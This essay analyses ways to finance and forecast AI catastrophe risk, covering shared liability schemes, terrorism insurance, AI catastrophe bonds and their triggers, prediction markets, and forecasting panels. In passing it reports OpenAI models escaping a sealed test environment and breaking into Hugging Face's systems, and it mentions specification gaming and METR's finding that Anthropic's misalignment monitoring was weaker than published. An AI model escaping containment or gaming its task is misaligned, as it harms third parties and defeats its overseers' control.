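*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes something like Price-Anderson's industry layer for AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness. Suppose the damages are $30 billion and the responsible company can pay $10 billion. Three competitors with risk scores of 50, 30 and 20 would then pay $10 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion of the remaining $20 billion.

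Friedman hopes that making AI developers liable for one another's failures would lead them to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling AI systems. They might also form a mutual insurer to cover this liability. The simplest way to discourage a developer from taking risks at its competitors' expense would be to make it pay all it can before they owe anything. Friedman is not sure this is wise for AI, because it could bankrupt a company about to make an important safety breakthrough. Alternatives include making competitors contribute only above a fixed dollar threshold, or treating their contributions as a loan that the responsible company must repay.

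The risk scores would come from a formula that might include computing power, the number of parameters in a developer's models and its AI revenue. With those inputs, smaller companies would owe less, but a developer that doubled its spending on safeguards without shrinking would owe the same amount, even though Friedman says that safer companies would owe less. He also warns in the same article that regulations based on parameter counts may miss dangerous systems as smaller models become more capable, and this is a problem for his formula too.

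The scheme depends on a court finding somebody liable, as Friedman acknowledges. That might never happen after an attack like the Lloyd's blackout, where investigators cannot identify the attackers. An AI catastrophe could also make every AI developer's share price collapse just as the bills arrive, so the competitors might be unable to pay too.

### Terrorism cover that policyholders pay for afterwards

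After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or limited the cover. Banks often require such insurance for loans, so construction projects stalled. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses and the government shares the largest losses. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. If the industry's total losses exceed $200 million, the government pays 80 percent of each insurer's losses above its deductible, up to a yearly cap of $100 billion on insured losses.

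The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance for this backstop and recovers its money after an attack through a surcharge on commercial policies. Suppose an attack causes $40 billion of insured losses, split equally between insurers and the government. If the $40 billion is below a threshold based on the industry's combined deductibles, the Treasury must collect 140 percent of its $20 billion share, or $28 billion. If losses exceed the threshold, part of the recovery becomes optional, and taxpayers may bear whatever the Treasury does not recover.

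Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. The term is fair in that insurers get free protection, but after a mid-sized attack the government would collect more than it paid out, and businesses across the country would pay for it. The surcharge is calculated from the cost of the attack, without any estimate of probability. Before an attack it is zero, whether terrorism is becoming more or less likely. Officials do learn about insurers' exposure from the Treasury's annual data call, but that is separate from the financing.

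A government that promises in advance to pay for AI catastrophes could ask for something in return, such as better security at the laboratories. Trout and colleagues also suggest that the government could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of frontier models. Insurers cannot run those tests themselves, so the backstop might improve private forecasts even if the government did not base its own charge on a forecast.

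### Can insurers tell which developers are careful?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on the history of cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) to argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that rewards safety. As CSIS summarizes their case, cyber insurers competed by lowering prices and broadening cover, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals. Cyber insurers could not see inside their customers' systems and never properly pooled their incident data, so they had little basis for charging a careful company less than a careless one of the same size. With AI, customers' systems change faster and insurers have fewer past losses to learn from.

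Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy. The difference is encouraging, but insurance may not explain all of it, because companies that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with and insurers turn away some of the worst risks.

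Trout also replies that even a crude premium restrains risky activity. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $1 for every thousand tasks that its agents perform. At a billion tasks a year, the premium is $1 million. The developer would save $500,000 by halving the number of tasks, but a lower accident rate per task would not reduce the premium. Trout argues that such a premium would slow the race between AI companies.

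How much insurance would slow AI companies depends on the amount of cover. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. If it bought $1 billion of cover at an expensive rate of 10 cents on the dollar, the premium would be $100 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of revenue at that pace. A company racing its competitors would hardly notice. A legal requirement to carry $50 billion of cover at the same rate would cost about 15 percent of revenue and might change the company's plans, but nobody sells that much cover.

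The premium also has to depend on how much of the dangerous activity a developer does. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A premium based on revenue or customers' usage would not have reflected this activity, because it took place during an internal test. A charge on computing power, including what the developer uses for training and testing, would match the activity more closely.

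Schwarcz and Wolff therefore seem right about what insurers can do now, at least for frontier developers, and Trout's argument about activity still holds if the cover is compulsory and large. The two sides agree more on policy than on prediction. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to collect standardized data on AI incidents, Trout wants transparency rules and clearer liability, and both proposals would help insurers distinguish between developers.

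### What an exclusion says about the danger

Many insurers have excluded AI from their liability policies, sometimes because they consider the risk too high. American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, and an insurer that adds an exclusion may expect more claims than its premiums can cover.

An insurer can have good reason to exclude a risk without thinking it likely. Imagine 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim this year. The expected loss is $100 million. If the claims are independent, the insurer will almost certainly pay between $70 million and $130 million. If they all come from one fault in a shared AI model, there is a 99 percent chance that it pays nothing and a 1 percent chance that it pays $10 billion. An insurer with $500 million of capital could cover the independent risks but would have to refuse the shared one,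 even though each customer is equally likely to have a loss in both cases.

Much of the evidence suggests that insurers exclude AI risks because losses could be correlated and the risks are poorly understood, rather than because insurers estimate the risks to be high. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re found that general liability insurers do not currently model or price AI risks, so their exclusions can hardly be based on a calculated probability. Insurers also have a commercial motive. An executive at Munich Re, which sells AI cover, expects exclusions to create demand from companies that want to buy back the missing protection.

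A regulator could learn more by asking insurers for quotes on several amounts of cover. If they would sell a developer $5 million of cover cheaply but refuse $5 billion, they are worried about how much they could lose at once. If they refuse even the $5 million, they either expect frequent claims or don't know how many to expect, and the regulator would need to see their claims records to find out which.

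## AI catastrophe bonds

Insurers turn down AI risks partly because one event could cost more than they own. Hedge funds, private equity firms and similar investors have far more money. They managed about $16.3 trillion at the end of 2023, while non-life insurers and reinsurers had $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion of capital, according to a Geneva Association report on cyber risk (2026). Catastrophe bonds have raised money from such investors since the 1990s, mostly to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. In January 2026, the entrepreneur Daniel Reti and the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in AI Frontiers that AI developers issue them too.

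### Where the money would go

The developer would issue its bond through a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal. The vehicle puts the investors' money into safe assets as collateral. Each year the developer pays a coupon, which works like an insurance premium, and the vehicle passes it on to the investors. In existing catastrophe bonds, investors also receive the interest on the collateral. Investors get their money back at the end date unless an event meets the trigger before then, in which case the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral and they lose that amount.

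Investors may not sell insurance without a license, so the vehicle, which is licensed, sells it for them. It also keeps the collateral away from creditors if the developer goes bankrupt.

A developer covered by a three-year, $100 million bond with a 12 percent coupon pays $12 million a year, or $36 million over the full term if no disaster occurs. If a disaster occurs in the second year, the investors could lose the whole $100 million. The developer would then have no cover left, because most catastrophe bonds pay only once.

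A standard catastrophe bond pays out to an insurer that has claims to settle. Reti and Weil write only that the collateral would "fund payouts", so it is unclear whether the money would go directly to victims or to the developer, who would then pay them. They think developers facing lawsuits might buy this cover voluntarily, and that regulators could also require a minimum amount for a license.

### What each trigger would measure

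A bond with a court-award trigger pays when a court orders the developer to pay damages. The closest existing equivalent is the indemnity trigger, under which the bond reimburses the issuer's actual losses. Most public cyber bonds use this trigger, according to Artemis. The price of a court-award bond would depend on the courts as well as the technology. If Congress made developers liable without proof of fault, the bond would immediately become riskier even though the AI systems had not changed. Lawsuits are also slow, and catastrophe bonds usually last two to five years, so either the investors' money stays locked up until the judgment or the cover expires before it.

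A bond with a parametric trigger pays out when a measurement, such as an earthquake's magnitude, crosses a threshold. Reti and Weil's example for AI is a system that autonomously gains access to resources above a set level. Payment would be quick, but it would depend on the measured event rather than the harm. A trigger based on AI systems breaking into other companies' computers might have paid out when OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face in July 2026, even if no one lost much money. If the trigger required the AI to act alone, the bond would pay nothing for the Lloyd's blackout if human hackers used AI to plan it.

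Readers of the proposal on the AI Frontiers newsletter pointed out this difficulty. One asked what it means for an AI to control resources, and whether money in a human's name would count if that human did whatever the AI wanted. The same reader asked about a case where AI helps someone obtain a biological weapon that a person then releases.

An industry-index trigger pays when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total. Swiss Re's Matterhorn Re bond uses this kind of trigger for cyberattacks. Its investors start losing money when industry losses reach $9 billion and lose everything at $11.5 billion, so if the payout rises evenly, losses of $10 billion would cost them 40 percent of their investment. An AI version would still require someone to decide which losses AI caused, though not which developer was at fault. Reti and Weil concede that such a trigger could weaken each developer's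 incentive to be careful, since its competitors would share the cost of its failures.

They think combining a technical trigger with a court trigger may be most practical at first. A technical failure would move the collateral into escrow, and victims would be paid once a court confirmed liability. This secures the funds early, though victims would wait about as long as they would under a pure court trigger. Catastrophe bonds also commonly use a modeled-loss trigger, which calculates the payout by running data about the disaster through a computer model, but no such model exists for AI catastrophes.

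The choice matters a great deal to anyone who wants to read the price as a forecast. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and courts would hold it liable in half of such cases. A measurement detects 80 percent of disasters but gives a false alarm in 2 percent of years without one. Four competitors each have the same chance of causing a disaster, and the risks of all five companies are independent.

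| Trigger | What has to happen | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Court award | The developer causes a disaster and a court holds it liable | 0.5% |
| Parametric | The measurement crosses its threshold, with or without a disaster | 2.8% |
| Industry index | Any of the five developers causes a disaster | 4.9% |
| Escrow, then court | The measurement detects the disaster and a court holds the developer liable | 0.4% |

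The probability that investors would price varies about twelvefold across the rows, even though the danger from this developer is the same in each. Investors also charge differently for different kinds of trigger. Spreads on bonds with different triggers have diverged clearly since 2020, according to data from the investment manager Man Group, reported by Artemis. An index trigger appeals to investors partly because they need not worry about how the issuer handles its claims.

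### What $50 million a year would buy

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year, and add what they call a risk multiple of 4 to 6:

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

That gives a coupon of 2% + 4 × 2% = 10% at the low end and 2% + 6 × 2% = 14% at the high end. They take historical multiples of roughly 2 to 5 from Artemis, which uses the market's usual measure, the whole spread divided by the expected loss, but they then add the expected loss a second time. By the usual measure, their bonds have multiples of 5 to 7, and multiples of 4 to 6 would have given a coupon of 8% to 12%.

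The proposal estimates the size of the market by assuming that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. It calls this plausible because frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. If annual payments equal 10 to 14 percent of the cover, the total of $50 million would buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

Split evenly, a total of $350 million to $500 million would give each of the five bonds $70 million to $100 million. OpenAI can reportedly already buy about $300 million of ordinary insurance. Together, the five bonds would pay about 2 percent of the insured claims in the milder Lloyd's blackout scenario. Reti and Weil call their total a minimum and think that regulation and growing confidence could raise it to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

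Under the proposal's assumptions, developers would pay $50 million a year for cover with an expected payout of $7 million to $10 million. Bonds are expensive partly because every dollar of cover must be backed by a dollar of collateral, while an insurer can back many policies with the same capital. Trout and colleagues give this as the reason catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover.

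The coupon may also be too low for a first issue. Beazley's 2024 cyber bonds had multiples of 10.5 to 11.3, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, and investors in those bonds could consult commercial cyber models. At a multiple of 11, an expected loss of 2 percent would mean a coupon of 22 percent, and $50 million would buy only $227 million of cover.

The expected loss of 2 percent matters just as much. It is Reti and Weil's own estimate, and they acknowledge that the true probability is highly uncertain. If the expected loss were 4 percent and their multiples stayed the same, the coupon would be 20 to 28 percent and the cover would halve.

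### The Catastrophic Risk Index

A proposed Catastrophic Risk Index would give investors an independent rating of each developer's safety practices. The coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge tied to the rating, so that safer developers pay less. Reti and Weil think an industry consortium or a standards authority could build the index from the work of existing evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI safety institute. Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that quantifies AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' *Daniel Reti*, so he might profit from demand for such ratings.

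If the index sets part of the coupon, a change in the coupon may only repeat a change in the index. Suppose the evaluators downgrade a developer and its coupon rises from 12 to 14 percent. Investors have not done anything yet, though a regulator might mistake the increase for their judgment. The bond's resale price is more informative. If investors think 14 percent is fair pay for the new level of danger, a bond with a face value of $100 still trades at $100. If they now want 17 percent, they will pay only about $97.40 for a bond with one year left, because it will pay $114 if nothing goes wrong, which is 17 percent more than $97.40. Only the discount of about $2.60 reflects investors' judgment, and part of it could be a higher charge for bearing risk rather than a higher estimate of the danger.

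Evaluators can check whether a laboratory secures its models and tests them for dangerous abilities, but the resulting safety rating is not a probability. Somebody has to decide how many percentage points a bad result should add to the bond's coupon, and the proposal has no formula for this.

The index could still make developers more careful without forecasting anything. A surcharge for poor security gives a laboratory a reason to improve it, but at the proposed scale the surcharge would be too small to notice. If a bad rating raised a developer's annual rate all the way from 10 to 14 percent on $100 million of cover, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year, about what Anthropic took in every hour in the first half of 2026.

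The disclosure needed before a sale might help regulators most. Reti and Weil expect that developers would have to publish technical and operational risk metrics and submit to outside audits before anyone would buy their bonds. Regulators could read the same documents, and the law could require them even if no developer issued a bond.

### If nobody buys

Reti and Weil would read a failed sale as a sign of greater danger. But besides an unclear trigger, investors could have several other reasons to stay away:

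- Their technology shares would probably fall in the same disaster. Reti and Weil suggest betting against technology stocks to offset this, but such bets cost money and would make the bond less attractive.
- They might be unable to sell the bond later. Fund managers have indicated that liquidity would be crucial to putting more money into cyber risk, according to Johansmeyer, in *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital*.
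- Their money could be stuck for years after an incident. When the first cyber bonds came out, Baker of the modeling company CyberCube told Artemis, investors' last questions were less about the models than about how the bonds would work in practice, including how long their capital could be locked in.
- Their rules might not allow it. The European securities regulator has created some uncertainty about whether a popular type of EU fund may hold catastrophe bonds at all. At the end of September 2025, 17 such funds held almost $18 billion in the sector, though most of the market participants who spoke to Artemis were not very worried.
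- They might suspect that the developer knows something they do not, and that it is buying cover for that reason.

Sometimes no one issues catastrophe bonds even though investors would buy them. As of early September, no insurer had issued a cyber catastrophe bond in the main institutional market in 2026. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) attributes this to conditions in the wider insurance market. Ordinary reinsurance was plentiful, so insurers had less need of bonds. The lack of new bonds does not show that cyberattacks had become more or less likely. AI developers have fewer alternatives than cyber insurers do, but a developer that found 14 percent too expensive might also drop its bond before offering it to anyone.

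A failed sale is weak evidence of danger, because new products often fail anyway. If a first AI bond would fail 90 percent of the time when the danger is high and 70 percent of the time when it is low, a regulator who began with even odds that the danger is high should raise her estimate only to 56 percent after a failure. She could learn more by asking the investors who declined whether any coupon would have changed their minds. An investor who wants a 25 percent coupon has put a price on the risk, while one who would refuse even 50 percent probably objects to something in the contract or doubts that she understands it.

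### Would trading add information?

Trout and colleagues think the product's complexity and the large knowledge gap between frontier developers and everyone else would limit, in practice, how well a bond market could combine what many people privately know about AI's tail risks. Somebody would still have to make a costly assessment of the risk before the bond could go on sale, so they conclude that bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. Weil is among the report's many listed contributors, though this does not commit him to every claim in it.

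The objection is persuasive for the day of the sale, when most buyers would rely on the same documents. The best reply is that the bond keeps trading afterwards. A fund that employs AI specialists could sell when a new model looked more dangerous than expected, or buy when an audit went well. Over two or three years, the price might come to reflect a lot of information that the original assessment lacked.

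In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike took millions of computers offline, but cyber bond prices did not move. According to Artemis' *CrowdStrike outage*, market participants either thought the bonds were safe or did not know enough when dealers drew up that Friday's price sheets. Artemis also reported one investment manager's view that the outage alone was unlikely to cause losses on the bonds, but that many investors might still lack a clear understanding of cyber risks and triggers. The steady prices were probably correct, but they don't show that investors understood the risk, because prices could also have stayed steady if investors had understood nothing.

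Bond prices in a well-informed market can also fail to reflect news that matters to a regulator. Artemis' *Reinsurance linked investment* reports that in July 2026 Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds should withstand the turbulence from Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, because they cover single events and pay out only when losses exceed a high threshold. If Man Group is right, AI could cause many medium-sized attacks without moving the price of these bonds.

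Trading is also likely to be thin. The Geneva Association found that the first cyber bonds had a narrow group of investors and limited resale trading, and AI bonds of $70 million to $100 million each would be unlikely to attract more investors or trade more often. The people who know most about a developer's models work for the developer, which would presumably forbid them to trade its bonds. Later trading could add some information, but Trout and colleagues seem right that most of it would have to come from the original assessment.

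### Bonds for today's AI failures

In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) apply the same structure to systems already in use. They focus on what they call rogue behavior rather than existential risk. Examples include specification gaming, where a system satisfies the wording of its task but defeats the purpose, and a chatbot that keeps giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. Victims would receive the collateral directly, without a long lawsuit.

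Many such harms are small for a bond. In one case the paper describes, a Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 to a man whom its Gemini chatbot had wrongly identified as the owner of a betting site. It would take 250 such awards to reach $1 million. Papyshev and colleagues accept that ordinary insurance should handle predictable incidents, and they reserve the bonds for unpredictable ones with severe consequences.

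Papyshev and colleagues propose that each developer write its own trigger before the sale, because they believe no regulator could list every possible failure in advance. Accredited auditors would rate the developer's risk management and its proposed trigger. Investors would demand a higher yield for a vague or narrow trigger, or refuse to buy. Reti and Weil also expect designs to vary at first, but they don't treat this as a principle.

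To show how this would reward safety, they model the effect of an AI system as a random number with average μ and uncertainty s. The bond pays victims if the effect falls to a harmful level τ or below. The probability that investors assign to this is

F = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

Suppose the average is 0 and the trigger is at −10. With an uncertainty of 3, investors estimate a 3.4 percent chance of a payout. If the developer explains its system better and the uncertainty falls to 2, they estimate a 0.7 percent chance and accept a lower yield. They would also accept a lower yield if the developer made the system safer, which would raise the average.

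The model assumes that the distribution F represents investors' beliefs and that even the developer does not know the true distribution. A company that made investors overconfident would therefore get the same discount as one that gave them good reason for confidence. The mathematics shows that investors charge less when they feel safer, but nothing in it links how safe they feel to the actual danger.

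Even their beliefs are hard to recover from the yield. In the model, an investor puts all her money into either the bond or a safe asset. She is indifferent between them when

1 − e^(−a × r) = (1 − F) × (1 − e^(−a × R))

where r is what a dollar in the safe asset becomes, R is what a dollar in the bond becomes if there is no payout, and a is her dislike of risk. With a safe return of 4 percent and a 1 percent chance of losing everything, an investor with a = 1 wants 1.9 percentage points above the safe return. One with a = 3 wants 8.2 points for exactly the same chance.

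The same equation applies to Reti and Weil's claim about unsold bonds. If F is above e^(−a × r), the investor won't buy at any yield. That limit is 35 percent when a = 1 and 4.4 percent when a = 3. In the model, a failed sale therefore means that investors think the danger exceeds some level, but an observer can't tell what that level is without knowing how cautious they are. Real funds can put a small part of their money into a bond, so they should tolerate much more risk than this investor.

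Papyshev and colleagues call the market price a discovery mechanism, but they expect investors to rely on auditors rather than estimate the probability of a payout directly. The auditors would certify that a developer follows good practices without predicting what its systems will do, so nobody would be responsible for estimating that probability. As with the Catastrophic Risk Index, the yield could largely reflect the rating.

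Failures of present-day systems should be frequent enough to test the ratings. If 100 bonds each had a 5 percent chance of paying out in a year, about five would pay out each year, and within a few years one could check whether poorly rated developers had more payouts. But a developer might avoid a payout because its bond defined failure narrowly, so the comparison would work only if the bonds used similar definitions.

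## Markets, tournaments and scenario exercises that only estimate risk

A regulator who only wants to know how dangerous AI is can pay people to forecast the risk. This costs far less than having investors put up hundreds of millions of dollars, because nobody has to set money aside to compensate victims.

### Paying for accuracy

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. The squared penalty described earlier is proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks the power-grid blackout has a 2 percent chance of happening next year, and she reports a probability x. Her expected penalty is

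0.02 × (1 − x)² + 0.98 × x²

Her expected penalty is lowest when x is 0.02, or 2 percent. If she reports 0.5 percent, perhaps because her employer would like a reassuring number, her expected penalty rises by the square of the difference, 0.015², or 0.000225. With a maximum penalty of $1,000, understating the danger fourfold would cost her 22.5 cents on average.

A logarithmic rule penalizes such errors more heavily. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. At $1,000 per point, reporting 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent costs her $12.84 on average, but she would owe $5,298 if the blackout happened. A forecaster who had called the blackout impossible would then owe an infinite amount.

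### A market with a sponsor

In an ordinary prediction market, someone with information about the blackout may find nobody to trade with. Robin Hanson (2003), an economist, solved this in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* by turning the logarithmic rule into an automatic trader that always quotes a price. Anyone can move the price from an old probability to a new one. If the event happens, she receives

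b × ln(new ÷ old)

and if it does not, she receives b × ln((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old)). A negative result means that she pays. The sponsor chooses b, which sets the size of the stakes.

Suppose b is $10,000 and the price starts at 0.5 percent. A trader who has studied power plants raises it to 2 percent. She gains $13,863 if the blackout happens and loses about $152 if it does not, so if 2 percent is right, her expected gain is $128. Later traders can move the price again, but their gains and losses largely cancel out, and the sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last prices. The sponsor can lose at most b × ln(1 ÷ 0.005), or $52,983, if the last trader is certain of a blackout and is right. In a year without a blackout, it loses at most about $50.

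The sponsor pays little for information, but $128 is a small reward for studying power plants. A trader who correctly moved a price from 50 to 80 percent in the same market could expect $1,927. To raise the reward for the blackout research to about $12,800, the sponsor would have to set b at $1 million and risk losing up to $5.3 million. That maximum loss is still much less than the $50 million a year that developers would pay for the bonds in the AI Frontiers proposal.

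### What panels and tournaments predict

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments on geopolitics). In its first surveys, the panel included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the newest estimates of the risk of catastrophe, from a survey in May and June of that year.

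In answer to one question, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened at all, it was as likely as not to happen by 2035. They most often expected it to result from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The Lloyd's blackout, at $243 billion, would exceed the damage threshold.

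The institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Experts answered once for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and once for a world where it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Their median answers were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
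| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85 percent.

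The two groups almost certainly meant different things by a catastrophe. The Delphi experts rated risks as varied as false information and the centralization of power, and few people expect false information to kill a tenth of humanity. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise, while the institute reports medians.

Differences in definition do not explain all the disagreement, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through the question together. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

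The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on forecasts they had made in 2022. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, so past accuracy does not yet show which group to believe.

A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree or how unsure each of them is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty about the answer accounted for the other half.

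Forecasts for 2100 are too distant to score. A common workaround is to ask forecasters what other people will say, since the organizers can check that sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for its scenarios of AI progress, and the average expert predicted that 23 percent of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute originally reported this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. It changed the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expert who is certain that progress will be slower could still answer 23 percent if she expects that share of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

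Forecasters also need to know exactly which events will count. In the 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models. A catastrophe bond with a badly worded trigger has the same problem, but its wording also determines who gets paid.

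Panels can estimate how a risk changes under different assumptions, which a single market price does not show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under different assumptions about AI capabilities and safeguards. Comparing the estimates with and without a safeguard gives an estimated reduction in risk, which a regulator could weigh against the safeguard's cost.

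### Risk reports

AI developers also publish their own risk assessments, which have no price and often no probability. Anthropic reported that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The evaluation group METR examined this claim in October 2026 in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

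METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic showed METR but withheld from the public also made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

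Outside traders could not have learned this from the public version. METR's reasons are also more useful to a regulator than a percentage alone, because they show which safeguards need work and when the conclusion might stop being true. But nobody can score "low" for accuracy, because one reader may take it to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, and both could say afterwards that the report had supported their estimate.

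### Why markets struggle with small probabilities

Suppose a claim that pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens within ten years trades at 20 cents. A sceptic who is certain that there will be no catastrophe can bet against it by paying 80 cents now to receive $1 in ten years. That is a return of about 2.3 percent a year. If a safe government bond pays 3 percent, she does better to buy the bond and leave the price alone. She would start to bet only if the claim rose above about 26 cents. (If the catastrophe would leave nobody to collect, believers have no reason to trade either.)

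A shorter contract reduces the problem. Over one year at 3 percent interest, a sceptic who is certain the event won't happen will bet against any price above 2.9 cents. But if the true probability is 1 in 200, a price of 2.9 cents is almost six times what it should be, and she still has no reason to bet against it.

If an exchange paid interest on traders' deposits, the sceptic would earn her 2.3 percent on top of the safe return, and the bet would look attractive. Interest would hardly help with smaller probabilities. If a ten-year claim trades at 2 cents and she thinks the true chance is 0.5 percent, betting against it earns her only about 0.15 percent a year above the safe return, before fees.

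Hanson's automatic trader does not remove the difficulty either. With its liquidity parameter b set at $10,000, a sceptic who pushes a ten-year price from 20 percent down to 2 percent has to risk $23,026 to gain $2,029. Even if she is certain to win, her return is only about 0.8 percent a year.

Evidence from real exchanges suggests that cheap contracts are often overpriced. Bettors have long tended to pay too much for unlikely outcomes, which economists call long-shot bias. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) studied more than 300,000 contracts on the American exchange Kalshi and found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60 percent of their money. Becker (2026), in *The Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets*, found a milder bias in about 72 million Kalshi trades. Contracts trading at 5 cents paid off 4.2 percent of the time.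 The bias was much worse at 1 cent, where traders who accepted an offer won only 0.43 percent of the time.

*Exploring Decentralized Prediction Markets* (Reichenbach and Walther, 2025) found no general long-shot bias on Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, although traders tended to favor "Yes". In a contract on whether a catastrophe will happen, "Yes" is the long shot, so a preference for it would raise its price, as long-shot bias would.

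A regulator could try to correct for the bias, for example by reading a price of 1 cent as a probability of 0.43 percent. However, such a correction would be based mostly on trades on events like football matches and elections, which happen often and settle quickly. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and estimates of how large the correction should be differ between studies.

### The Treasury's terrorism scenario

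Every year, as part of the terrorism backstop, the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The exercise, which the Treasury calls a data call, avoids the problem of small probabilities because insurers do not have to estimate how likely the attack is. The first data call, in 2016, was voluntary, but reporting has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers.

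The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists hijack a cargo jet as it leaves Dulles airport and blow it up 70 meters above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The explosion damages everything within 500 meters, including eleven data centers and an electrical substation. At the same moment, malware that the group planted earlier disables a large cloud provider. A quarter of the provider's services return after 18 hours, and the last quarter after a week.

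The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the explosion, the percentage of damage at each distance and the share of workers killed. Each insurer checks these against the policies it has sold, then reports its total loss and how much of it the insurer, its customers, its reinsurers and the government would each pay. The Treasury estimates that the whole form, which also covers premiums and policy limits, takes a larger insurer about 90 hours to complete.

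The Insurance Services Office, a private company, collects the answers and passes them to the Treasury in combined or anonymous form. Large domestic insurers with at least 99.7 percent of that group's premiums responded in 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Small insurers skip the scenario. The others expected these losses:

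| Insurers | Share of premiums in the program | Insured loss | Part the government would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large domestic insurers | 78% | $4.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Captives | 5% | $4.7 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Foreign specialty insurers | 6% | $5.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total | 89% | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

The results show that captives, which insure their own parent companies, collect 5 percent of the premiums but would bear almost a third of the loss and receive nearly half of the government's payments. That could matter for AI if developers insure themselves through captives. The cloud outage would cost insurers about eight times as much as the explosion.

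The $14.6 billion total probably overstates the cost of any single attack. The Treasury told each insurer to choose the cloud provider whose failure would hurt it most, so the total may combine one insurer's losses from an outage at Amazon with another's from an outage at Microsoft.

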